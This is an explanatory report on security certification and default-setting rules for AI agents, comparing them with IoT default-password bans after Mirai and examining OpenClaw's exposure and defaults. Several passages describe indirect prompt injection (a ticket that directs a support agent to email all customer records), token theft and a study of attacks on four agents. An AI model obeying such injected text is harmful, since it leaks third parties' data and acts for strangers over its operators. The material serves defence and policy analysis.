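# Security certification and default-configuration rules for AI agent software

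## What AI agent software does and why its security might need rules

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. A language model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time. A tool is a function, such as a web search, a database query or an email, that the surrounding software carries out when the model's text calls for it. To work on live business systems, an agent needs a production credential, which is a password, key or token that gives access to those systems and their real data, not test copies. Many of these agents also read untrusted content, meaning text or files (such as emails, web pages and support tickets) that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have written.

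Security certification and default-configuration rules are two ways governments, buyers and standards bodies could make AI agent software safer. Most of these ideas were first tried on connected devices such as cameras and routers, partly in response to the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices. The rules would apply to both the provider, which is the company or project that makes the agent software and sets its defaults, and the deployer, which is the person or organisation that installs the agent and gives it credentials.

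Agents have spread quickly. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with them (cited in Staufer, Feng and colleagues, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 2026). Traficom, the Finnish communications agency, warns in *Cybersecurity of AI agents* (2026) that agents are now so easy to obtain or build that organisations may start using them without being sure they are secure.

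### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in open-source agents such as OpenClaw, which people run on their own machines. An incoming message, a call from another program or a timer starts the loop. The runtime, the ordinary program code around the model, then assembles the text that the model will receive, called the context. The context includes the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions, the conversation so far and the event that started the loop. If the model's output requests a tool, the runtime extracts the tool's name and arguments, executes the call and adds the result to the context. The model then uses the longer context to produce its next output. The loop stops when an output signals that the task is complete or when the runtime reaches a set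 number of steps.

Let Mₖ be the context in round k, starting with M₀. The model's output is xₖ = LLM(Mₖ). If xₖ requests a tool, the runtime executes the call and obtains a result rₖ. The next context is Mₖ₊₁ = Mₖ + xₖ + rₖ, where the plus sign means appending text. Unless the runtime shortens the context, every tool result stays in the model's input for every later round.

The model only produces text. The runtime uses a stored credential to log in to the database or the mail server, and that server receives a valid login regardless of what text led to the call. On six of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, a new email or a database change can trigger a deployed agent, with no human involvement while the task runs.

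An online shop might use a support agent that reads the tickets customers submit through a web form, holds a credential for the shop's production database, and can send email. When a customer asks where an order is, the runtime places the ticket in the context after the shop's standing instructions, and the model outputs a request to query the database for the order number. The runtime runs the query with the stored credential and adds the row with the delivery date to the context. On the next round, the model outputs a call to the email tool with a short reply.

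Suppose another ticket contains an ordinary complaint followed by a paragraph telling the software to look up the names and addresses of all customers for an audit and email them to a specified address. If the model outputs that query, the runtime will run it because the credential covers the whole customer table, and the email tool will send the results. The attacker can therefore get the data without stealing a password or finding a flaw in the database.

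### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

The shop's instructions, the ticket and the query results come from people with very different authority over the agent, but the runtime joins them into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the model process the whole sequence, with no hard boundary between instructions and data. Pirch and colleagues found this shared context in all four agents they tested, including one whose developers had made security a primary goal.

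In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in untrusted content, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs only a way to place text where the agent will read it, not access to the agent's settings or the user's account.

Whether a command in a ticket is part of an attack depends on whether the sender is entitled to give it. A support agent should act on "Please send my invoice to my accountant" when the account's owner writes it, but the same words from someone else are an attempt at theft. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore defines the attack by authorisation, saying that it occurs when the agent carries out a task that an unauthenticated source commanded. On this view, a filter that inspects only the wording cannot separate good requests from bad ones.

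Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's data separately so the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that there may never be an equivalent fix for language models, because they predict the next token from all the text so far and do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers can mark outside text with tags, and model makers can train models to prioritise the operator's instructions, but these measures only make attacks harder. He advises assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what the agent's tools can then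 do, since the worst case is the damage an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

The support agent example closely resembles an attack that the security firm General Analysis demonstrated in 2025. An attacker could plant instructions in a customer message that made a developer's coding agent copy private records out of a database hosted by Supabase. According to Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), the agent read customer messages while holding a key that bypassed the database's row-level security, the rules on which user may see which rows. In its reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase acknowledged that its countermeasures, including warnings to the model wrapped around query results, had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. It also said that no customer had reported a leak by this route.

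More recent cases involve products in commercial use. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes weaknesses in Salesforce's agents that allowed prompt injection to expose customer records without any victim clicking anything. The researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, by testing customer-service chatbots. One technique, described in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf* (Heaton, 2026), used the "email me this transcript" feature to send phishing messages from the company's own address. These are mostly researchers' findings, which provide better evidence that the attacks work than of how much money anyone has lost. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for such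 attacks.

### The economic case for rules

The argument for rules is that buyers cannot tell safe agents from unsafe ones, and that the people who choose an agent do not bear all the harm it causes. If neither were true, providers would have good reason to fix unsafe agents unprompted, and the danger by itself would not justify regulation.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson applied the first half of that argument to security products, using the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. If 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which, a buyer has even odds of getting either and will pay up to $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on offer. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000. Good products leave the market because their sellers can't prove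 their quality.

Buyers of agents are in much the same position. Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 products in their index disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no public information on third-party testing. The gaps were widest among agents for businesses, where 69 of 104 safety-related entries were blank. Some products may have safeguards that were not disclosed, and the index covers safety in general as well as security. Still, a shop comparing two support agents would have little information on which to base its choice. Providers also cannot foresee every setting in which deployers will use their products, and deployers cannot inspect the underlying model.

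Some experimental evidence suggests that disclosure would help. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports a study in which participants decided whether to rely on AI systems of uncertain quality. Even partial disclosure helped them avoid the bad ones, though they still used the AI too little under full disclosure. Participants could also learn from experience, whereas a shop may see nothing wrong with an insecure agent until a breach occurs.

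Rules may also be needed because insecure agents can harm people who didn't choose to use them. The customers whose addresses leak from the shop's database did not choose the support agent and had no say over its credential. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and Anderson showed its effect with cash machines. When a US customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, and banks grew careless until fraud became epidemic. US banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

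Harm can also spread far beyond the software where it starts. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a library that many programs use to connect to language models. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack affected over 2,500 organisations and exposed data including credentials. The attack used a compromised software component, not a prompt injection, but it similarly harmed people far removed from the original mistake.

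Competition can make security worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Anderson, describing the same pressure in 1990s software, argued that when a market's early leader tends to win, it is rational to ship first and fix problems later, and to leave out security features that make developers' work harder.

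The market does supply some security. The shop would suffer from a leak too, and 18 of the 30 indexed products have a bug bounty or some other channel for reporting flaws. Large buyers can demand test results or, as Traficom observes of sectors with high security needs, build their own agents. The information problem is worst for small deployers with no security staff. The harm to third parties arises whoever the deployer is, and better information for buyers does not prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that audits and certificates are useful signals when they are costly to fake, but that where the harm to outsiders is large, only liability restores the incentive to prevent it.

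### The case against early rules

Cost is the most familiar objection. Software companies often provide assurance through a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines a firm's security controls. Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing* puts the usual price for a start-up at $20,000 to $50,000, and the work takes several months. This rough figure covers the company's controls, not tests of an agent. It is trivial for a large vendor but may be prohibitive for a volunteer project, and several of the most popular agents are open-source projects only months old. To address this, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a security law for hardware and software products, exempts open-source software that its makers do not monetise. The exemption spares volunteers but leaves some widely used software outside the law's main duties.

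Rules can also go out of date. OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025, more than a year after the EU adopted that law. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, was still gathering basic facts. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked how mature the available protections were and how they might need to change. A rule that required providers to block known attack phrases would have become ineffective, since attackers can reword an instruction without limit. EU lawmakers chose "objective-oriented and technology-neutral" requirements to keep the law from going out of date. Such wording lasts longer, but a small provider may struggle to work out what it requires of an agent. Rules based on older principles are much less likely to become outdated. One such principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only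 the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. It applies regardless of which model an agent uses or how the attacker phrases the ticket.

Waiting also carries risks. SQL injection became known in the 1990s and, according to David C, peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases. Better defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches. He expects a similar wave of breaches if developers build agents into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

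Judging by the evidence, the most serious objection to certification is that it can give false assurance. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* examined website privacy seals, which issuers granted without much checking. In a sample of more than 500,000 sites, 5.4% of those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy by an independent rating, compared with 2.5% of the rest, according to Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. The sites that most needed to look respectable sought the seal. Anderson saw a related fault in formal security evaluations. Once vendors paid for the evaluations, they could shop around for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions.

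AI software has already had a dispute over security certification. When malware hit LiteLLM, the company was advertising certification under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which is an international standard for managing information security. Its compliance firm, Delve, was facing public accusations over fake reports at the time. Delve denied the accusations and said that independent licensed auditors issue all final reports, according to TechInformed. The breach proves nothing about the quality of the audit, since even a flawless audit of the company might not have caught the malicious component. But it shows that customers could have inferred little about the software's security from the certifications.

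A rule might even reduce spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) cites earlier work on supply chains in which a model maker sells to firms that build products on its model. In that work, well-meant regulation can lower investment because the model maker and the firms have different incentives. For example, a provider might leave defenses against prompt injection to the model maker once the law makes the model maker responsible for them. The result is theoretical, and it bears more on how lawmakers divide the duties than on whether they should impose any.

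### The kinds of rule on offer

These objections apply more strongly to some kinds of rule than to others. Rules on defaults concern the settings in force when the deployer has changed nothing. Supabase recommends read-only mode for the connector between agents and its databases but leaves the user to switch it on, and a rule could require it to be on unless the user switches it off. Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets published requirements, and a provider may seek it even when the law does not require it. In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks a product against legal requirements, usually before sale. Labels give a few security facts to buyers who will never read an audit report. With purchasing conditions, a government or large company refuses to buy agents that lack certain protections, which can influence providers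 without binding anyone else. Liability applies after the damage, when the shop or its provider has to compensate the customers whose records were sent out by email.

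## Bans on default passwords in connected devices

The simplest default-configuration rules in force ban universal default passwords, which are factory passwords shared by every unit of a product. California's ban took effect in 2020, the UK's in 2024 and Australia's in March 2026. All three came after the Mirai botnet, which used a small number of shared passwords to do serious damage.

### How Mirai spread

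In the second half of 2016, the Mirai malware took over small internet-connected devices, such as cameras, and used them to flood chosen websites with traffic. Each infected device scanned the internet for others that accepted remote logins, then tried user names and passwords from a list of just over 60 pairs, mostly factory defaults that anyone could look up. Devices that accepted one of the pairs were soon infected too.

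*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked the botnet's growth over seven months. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November 2016, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. Antonakakis and April's slides for the study, also titled *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, sort 46 of Mirai's passwords by the type of device they opened. Twenty-six, including "666666", were for cameras and video recorders, and four were for routers.

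Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* describes how attacks from large numbers of these cheap devices temporarily disabled the hosting company OVH, the internet infrastructure company Dyn and the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs. OVH reported more than one terabit of traffic per second, the largest attack on public record at the time. The owner of a hijacked camera might notice nothing, so they had little reason to pay more for a secure one. The OECD's *Understanding the digital security of products* cites Mirai among its examples of the market failures behind insecure products.

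A narrow rule was attractive because the attack depended on units sharing the same password. If a model has one factory password, an attacker who learns it can get into every unit whose owner has not changed it. If the factory instead gives each unit a password of eight random characters, drawn from 26 letters and ten digits, there are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible passwords. An attacker trying a list of 60-odd guesses would then get into roughly one device in 45 billion.

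The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supported starting with a few basic requirements. The NCSC said the top three principles in a government code of practice, which included the ban on default passwords, would make "the most fundamental difference" to the vulnerability of consumer devices, according to slides on the UK regime from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

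### What the rules require

California acted first, with a general duty and a specific way to meet it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018), in force since 1 January 2020, a manufacturer must give a connected device "reasonable" security features that suit its function and the information it handles. Where people can log in from outside the local network, the law deems either of two arrangements reasonable:

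- each unit has its own preprogrammed password;
- the device makes the user create a new means of authentication before it grants access for the first time.

This is not strictly a ban, because a manufacturer could argue that some other feature is reasonable. Even a unique password must suit the device and its data. Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.91.04* shows that both options remained in the statute after an amendment took effect in January 2023.

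The European standards body ETSI set out the password rule in more detail in EN 303 645, published in June 2020. The standard grew out of the UK's 2018 code of practice and covers 13 areas of security. Provision 5.1-1 requires every password to be unique to the device or defined by the user in any state other than the factory default. A device may therefore leave the factory with a shared setup password if the owner must replace it before normal use. Provision 5.1-2 requires manufacturers to generate pre-installed unique passwords in a way that reduces the risk of automated attacks on a whole class of device. Sequential passwords, such as camera001 and camera002, would satisfy 5.1-1 but fail 5.1-2. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

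The UK then turned part of this work into law through the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act 2022 and its 2023 regulations. The official guidance *Regulations: consumer connectable product security* lists three security requirements that have been in force since 29 April 2024. Manufacturers may not use universal default or easily guessable passwords. They must also publish information on how to report security problems and the minimum period for which a product will receive security updates. The law does not set the length of that period. It also does not cover medical devices, smart meters, or most laptops and desktop computers.

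Australia's password rule closely resembles the UK's. Passwords for a device's hardware and its included software must be unique per product or defined by the user (Department of Home Affairs, *Factsheet security standards for smart devices and consumer grade rules*). Unique passwords must not follow predictable patterns such as counters (Hamilton Locke, *From wrist to risk*). Manufacturers must also publish how to report flaws and how long they will provide updates. These duties apply to most household smart devices made on or after 4 March 2026, but not to smartphones, tablets, laptops or desktop computers (Department of Home Affairs, *Security standards for smart devices*).

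### Who declares compliance and who checks it

None of the three laws requires independent testing before a product is sold. In the UK, manufacturers declare their own compliance in a statement that must accompany the product, as InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act (PSTI)* explains. Importers and retailers also have duties. Australia requires a statement too, and Mondaq's *Malfunctioning machines to mandatory standards* reports that firms must keep records for at least five years.

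California requires no declaration. Only the Attorney General and local government lawyers can enforce its law, so the owner of a hijacked camera cannot sue under it. The law also sets no specific penalties, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California passes new connected device cybersecurity law*.

The UK regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), has much stronger powers. According to its *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024), OPSS can order a firm to correct a failure, stop sales or recall products, and can ask a court to order forfeiture. It can also fine a firm without going to a criminal court if it is satisfied on the balance of probabilities that the firm has broken a duty. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to *New product security regime for smart devices* (2024). If the breach continues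 after the payment deadline, OPSS can add up to £20,000 a day.

### What the evidence shows

The UK government commissioned a survey of manufacturers between November 2023 and April 2024, just before the duties took effect. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024) reports that only 33 of the 394 manufacturers identified took part. Of those 33, 17 said all their products already met the password requirement, while six said it was not relevant to them. Nineteen provided a contact for reporting security problems for all their products, and nine published update periods for all of them.

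The researchers also looked at public information on 70 companies and judged 32 of them at least partly compliant on passwords. Some firms declined the survey because they feared the consequences of admitting a failure, so its results probably overstate compliance. The results also describe the market before the law applied, so they don't show what changed afterwards.

Data on the duty to publish a way of reporting flaws go back further. Since 2018, the consultancy Copper Horse has checked whether makers of popular connected products have a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells security researchers how to report a flaw. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) found that 199 of 491 manufacturers (40.5%) had one, up from 9.7% in 2018. Only 27.7% passed a stricter test based on the UK law, which also requires companies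 to say how quickly they will respond.

It is unclear whether the UK law caused some of this rise. The share jumped from 24.0% in 2023 to 35.6% in 2024, the year the law took effect, and some of the new policies mention the PSTI regime. But in 2022 Copper Horse projected from the existing trend that the share would be slightly below 40% in 2025, which was almost exactly right. The match doesn't rule out an effect, because a large expansion of the sample in 2023 lowered the overall share and may have hidden some of the law's impact.

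Shop data are just as hard to interpret. Panesar and colleagues also checked the makers of popular connected products at large retailers for disclosure policies. At UK retailers, the proportion with a policy rose from 55 of 75 in 2024 to 70 of 81 in 2025. At US retailers, where no national law required such policies, it rose much faster, from 29 of 64 to 35 of 45. Manufacturers that sell in both countries may have adopted one policy everywhere because of the UK law, but an industry-wide trend would produce the same pattern. The 2025 sample also included fewer manufacturers per US shop, which may have favoured established brands. The law probably prompted some firms to act, but this evidence doesn't show how many, and it doesn't cover passwords.

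In the regime's first year, the regulator, OPSS, assessed 82 products and found that 75% of those the law covered fell short in some way. OPSS did not break that figure down by requirement, so the figure does not show how many products still had shared passwords. OPSS also checked the disclosure policies of 152 manufacturers and had to advise more than half of them about the requirements.

The following year, OPSS completed over 100 product assessments and checked more than 200 disclosure policies. It described its aims as supporting compliance and "building evidence for future enforcement". Its account of that work gives no failure rate to compare with the first year's.

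Formal penalties are much harder to find. OPSS says it publishes details of its enforcement action, but its list for October 2025 to March 2026 contains nothing under the PSTI Act. The entries concern products such as a network cable with an overstated fire rating, toys that could choke a child and flammable bath foam. Manufacturers may have corrected many products after advice or private correspondence, without a formal notice. Still, a manufacturer reading this list would find little evidence that ignoring the password rule leads to a penalty.

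Counts of infected devices would measure success more directly, but simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. The Mirai botnet had shrunk from 600,000 devices to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, almost three years before California's law took effect, so comparing 2016 with 2020 would make the law appear to have caused that decline.

Neither the UK surveys nor OPSS's reports track infections or shared passwords from before the law took effect to after, so they cannot isolate the effect of the ban. In August 2026 the government was still seeking businesses' views for an interim review of the law, according to the IoT Security Foundation's *PSTI roundtable*. Those views could reveal much about costs and confusion. To measure the effect on security, researchers would need to test devices made before and after the ban began and compare them with similar devices not covered by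 any ban.

### Why the rule is enforceable

Even without proof of its effect, the password ban has practical advantages that many security requirements lack. The main one is that an inspector can check the product itself, without reading the source code or auditing the company. If two cameras of the same model come with the same working password and neither requires the user to change it, that is good evidence of a breach of the ban. If the passwords differ, the inspector may need more units to rule out a counter or some other pattern, but this is still a factual question about the product. ETSI has published a separate specification, TS 103 701, for testing devices against its standard, and OPSS buys products from shops to check them.

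The fault is also cheap to fix before sale. A factory can print a different password on each unit's label, or the software can require the owner to choose one during setup. In interviews commissioned by DSIT, manufacturers and industry representatives generally considered the security requirements straightforward, except for the information on update periods, which firms found difficult because of complex global supply chains. Much of the expense came from the surrounding paperwork. Of 31 firms that answered, 27 had spent or planned to spend time learning about the law, and 21 had taken or planned to take legal advice.

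The ban has also stayed relevant as attackers changed their password lists. It prohibits sharing a password across units, so a longer list doesn't help an attacker much. A rule against only the passwords in Mirai's code would have worked until somebody wrote a new list.

Broader requirements are harder to enforce than a ban on default passwords. In *Security and Privacy Challenges in Standardized IoT Systems*, Mandalari and Stocker criticise security standards that demand "appropriate" protection or "effective" handling of flaws, because such words are hard to turn into measurable criteria. They want requirements that testers can check, preferably by automated means. California's law contains both kinds of rule. Lawyers could argue at length over whether a camera's security is "reasonable", but they could quickly settle whether its password is unique.

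Being easy to check doesn't make a rule effective. A disclosure policy is even easier to check than a password, since anyone can look for it on the company's website, but a company can publish one and still handle reports badly. Panesar and colleagues recount how a researcher in 2018 used the City of York Council's advertised process to report that an app exposed users' personal data, and the council reported the researcher to the police. They also found that the link to a disclosure policy in manuals for Tefal products no longer worked. A shared password, by contrast, is itself the weakness that the attacker exploits, so removing it stops that attack whatever the manufacturer's attitude to security.

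### Where the bans fall short

The most obvious gap in these bans is devices that people already own, because a new rule for manufacturers does not change the password on a camera installed in 2016. Lawmakers must also decide what to do about unsold stock. Electrical Safety First's *PSTI* explains that the UK regime made no exception for products already on the market, and manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that they might have to scrap existing stock. Australia avoided that cost by exempting everything made before 4 March 2026, so shops there can still sell older devices with shared passwords.

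Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together accounted for 41.5% of Mirai infections during its early spread, and a botnet can attack British websites from devices in any of them. A ban in one country protects devices in others only if manufacturers make the same change for every market. That seems likely for large brands, because maintaining two versions of a product costs more than maintaining one, but much less certain for firms that never sell in a country with a ban.

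A device could fully meet the password requirement and still have other weaknesses. The security company Kaspersky, which DSIT cites, identified two main ways of infecting connected devices, which are cracking weak passwords and exploiting flaws in network services. The ban addresses only part of the first problem, because owners who have to choose a password may choose a weak one. Mandalari and Stocker give the example of a device that encrypts its communications but doesn't check who is at the other end. They also describe attacks in which someone on the same network records a command and replays it to the device.

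Enforcement is weakest among obscure sellers. DSIT's researchers found that 88% of the brands they mapped sold through online marketplaces. Panesar and colleagues found that all the manufacturers they sampled at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a disclosure policy, compared with nine of 15 at Amazon UK. Walmart's US site was offering a vehicle tracker with no discernible brand, which leaves regulators and security researchers with no one to contact. New firms also keep entering the market, and only 16 of the 68 manufacturers that joined the survey in 2025 had a policy. In Australia, *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices* (Pascoe, Cheung and Tjeuw, 2026) reported mixed awareness of the new duties about six weeks after they took effect.

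Most AI agents are outside these laws. California's law defines a connected device as a physical object and does not make its manufacturer responsible for unaffiliated software that the user adds. The UK rules cover software that belongs to a connected product, which excludes separately installed agents such as OpenClaw. The UK rules could change, since the British government promised in October 2026 to consult on insecure technology and on who should be liable for breaches. Extending the PSTI Act is one option it is likely to consider, according to *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026).

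## Default settings in agent software

A rule on agents' default settings would need to cover more than passwords, because many of an agent's settings can give strangers access. OpenClaw is the best-documented example. In early 2026, security firms found tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations that anyone on the internet could reach, but they disagreed about whether the software's defaults were to blame. A secure-by-default rule would require that an agent's unchanged settings be safe and that weakening them take a deliberate act. Such a rule could have prevented much of the exposure if OpenClaw shipped open to the internet, but less of it if users opened their installations themselves.

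### Counting exposed installations

OpenClaw includes a program called the gateway, which receives messages for the agent and serves the control panel, a web page from which the owner runs the agent. The firms scanned the internet for signs of that page.

The scanning company Censys searched for the page's title and reported in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that it found 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. The search covered the software's two previous names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, but not OpenClaw, which the project had just adopted, so it probably missed the newest installations. Three days later the security firm Hunt.io searched for all three titles and found about 17,500 exposed installations, as it reported in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026).

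SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* reports the largest of the early counts. A search by page title found 24,034 installations, and a search for the small icon that browsers show beside the title found 40,214. Only 23,505 of these showed an active control panel. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* adds that the 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses. SecurityScorecard's figures are not all consistent, since its breakdown by hosting company lists 7,122 addresses out of a stated total of 4,574. The three counts support an estimate of "tens of thousands", but not a more exact figure.

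*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that Censys confirmed 63,070 live OpenClaw installations on 31 March, after the publicity had faded and the number had fallen sharply from a peak in February.

These figures count the control panels a stranger could reach, including many that a stranger couldn't use. Censys noted that most of the installations it saw still required a token, a long secret that works like a password. Estimates of how many were vulnerable are less reliable. Hunt.io treated every installation it found as vulnerable to a flaw called CVE-2026-25253, but a page title alone doesn't show whether the owner has installed the fix.

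### Whether OpenClaw shipped open to the internet

A program that listens only on 127.0.0.1, the "loopback" address, accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. One that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections from every network the machine is attached to. SecurityScorecard wrote that OpenClaw listens on 0.0.0.0 "out of the box" and blamed this default for the exposure, but Censys wrote that OpenClaw listens locally by default.

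The project's own documentation mostly supports Censys. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway listens only on loopback when installed directly on an ordinary machine. This was already true in February 2026, when SecurityScorecard published its report. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a third-party review of that month's source code, favors the project throughout, but it cites the line of code that makes loopback the default.

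Docker, which runs software in containers that each have their own private network, is the exception. Inside a container, loopback means the container itself, so even the owner's browser couldn't reach a gateway that listened only there. OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* explains that the Docker setup script therefore makes the gateway listen on all the container's addresses. Docker then forwards traffic to the gateway from a port on the host machine, which accepts connections from any network the host is on unless the user restricts it. A firewall may not block this traffic, because the usual rules for blocking incoming connections are not the only ones that handle it.

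SecurityScorecard was therefore wrong about the ordinary installation but partly right about Docker. OpenClaw's *Security* describes the project's defaults as conservative and lists container images, which "default to an exposed bind", as a deliberate exception. The container default has become more open. An earlier version of the documentation, preserved in OpenClaw's *document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat*, gave loopback as the default even in a container and included instructions for Docker users to change it. By May 2026, OpenClaw's release notes referred to separate defaults for containers.

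None of the counts separates Docker installations from ordinary ones, so the number of owners exposed by the Docker default is unknown. Some indirect evidence comes from Hunt.io, which found that about 47% of the installations it detected answered on OpenClaw's usual port, 18789, and 49% on the two standard web ports, 80 and 443. Hunt.io interprets the use of web ports as a sign of reverse proxies, programs that receive web traffic and pass it to another program. If a proxy runs on the same machine, the internet can reach the gateway even when the gateway listens only on loopback.

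Hunt.io also looked up 2,500 of the addresses and found that 98.6% belonged to hosting companies, which suggests that people had deliberately put the agent on a rented server. Someone who rents a server usually needs to reach it from elsewhere, so they change or work around a default that allows only local connections.

The Docker setup would have violated a rule requiring local-only listening on every installation route. Such a rule would not have stopped owners from opening the gateway themselves or putting a proxy in front of it. For owners who did, the important default was how the gateway responded when a stranger connected.

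### Trust in local connections

In early versions of OpenClaw, the gateway did not require a password for connections from the same machine. The February code review describes this as a design choice, based on the assumption that anyone who could run programs on the machine already controlled the agent. That assumption fails when the gateway is behind a reverse proxy, which receives a stranger's request and opens its own connection to the gateway from 127.0.0.1. Because this address is local, the gateway treats the stranger as the owner.

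GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes a flaw in the part of OpenClaw that receives iMessages through a program called BlueBubbles. The owner could set a password for incoming messages, but the software skipped the check for any request that came from loopback. Requests forwarded by a proxy on the same machine appeared to come from loopback, so anyone who could reach the proxy could send messages to the agent without the password, even if the owner had set one and left the gateway on loopback.

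OpenClaw has since changed this default. Its March 2026 release notes describe a test version that began requiring the token on one route for local connections. The current setup process generates a token even for a gateway that only local programs can reach. If a request appears to have come through a proxy that the owner hasn't listed as trusted, the gateway no longer treats it as local, and rejects it if authentication is off. The gateway also will not start on any address other than loopback until the owner has configured authentication.

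Two smaller fixes resemble the password bans on connected devices. The project's *Changelog* (2026) records a bug, fixed in version 2026.1.30, that could turn the default token into the word "undefined", in effect creating a universal default password. The gateway now rejects that word, along with blank tokens and the sample tokens in published examples, which some users would otherwise copy.

An even earlier change restricted who could talk to the agent. Before version 2026.1.8, a bot on a service such as Telegram could be open to anyone if its owner had not listed permitted senders. OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026) made "pairing" the default, which means an unknown sender gets a code and the agent ignores their messages until the owner approves the code. The owner has to change two settings to restore the old behaviour, which makes weakening security a deliberate choice.

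CVE-2026-25253 shows the limits of all these defaults. SecurityScorecard describes a malicious link that stole the owner's token when clicked, giving the attacker full control of the agent. The attack worked even if the gateway listened only on loopback, because the owner's browser could reach it from the same machine. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* gives a similar account. Hunt.io instead describes an unprotected web address that gave out stored keys, which neither of the other sources mentions.

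The project fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, before the public disclosure. But 78% of the active control panels that SecurityScorecard found still had one of the project's older names, so they predated the fix, and the default that mattered for their owners was how the software updated itself.

### Four agents at their recommended settings

Internet exposure is only one way to reach an agent. Pirch and colleagues at TU Berlin, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and the Berlin institute BIFOLD studied attacks by someone who can already send the agent messages or has persuaded its owner to install a malicious extension. They chose the most popular open-source agent of each of four types and kept the recommended settings wherever possible, because they expected a typical user to do the same.

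The researchers ran 16 attacks, 11 through chat messages and 5 through extensions. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which they restored to the same clean state before every attack. A monitor inside the operating system recorded which files the agent touched and which connections it made, so the result didn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if it worked at least once.

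| Agent | Approach | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Broad features and ease of use | 16 of 16 |
| NemoClaw | Runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 of 16 |
| Nanobot | Very small code base | 7 of 15 that applied |
| IronClaw | Rewritten with security as a main goal | 7 of 12 that applied |

The study tested a version of OpenClaw from mid-April, which already had the January and February fixes that dealt mainly with strangers getting in. It left out the web control panel and assumed that pairing worked, so it measured how much damage a permitted sender or an extension could do.

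Sandboxing, which restricts a program to certain files and resources, made the clearest difference. The researchers tested it with five attacks, such as asking the agent to read a secret from the owner's home folder or rewrite its own code. All five worked on OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. One worked on IronClaw and one on NemoClaw, both because of small setup mistakes. None worked on Nanobot, but the researchers had turned on its sandbox, as the project's instructions recommend. Nanobot ships with the sandbox off so that it also runs on Windows and macOS.

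Two attacks worked on all four agents, none of which had any protection against either. In the first, a user asked the agent for a secret that another user had told it. On a shop's support agent, this would let one customer read what another had written. In the second, the attacker got the agent to send a message to someone who had never contacted it.

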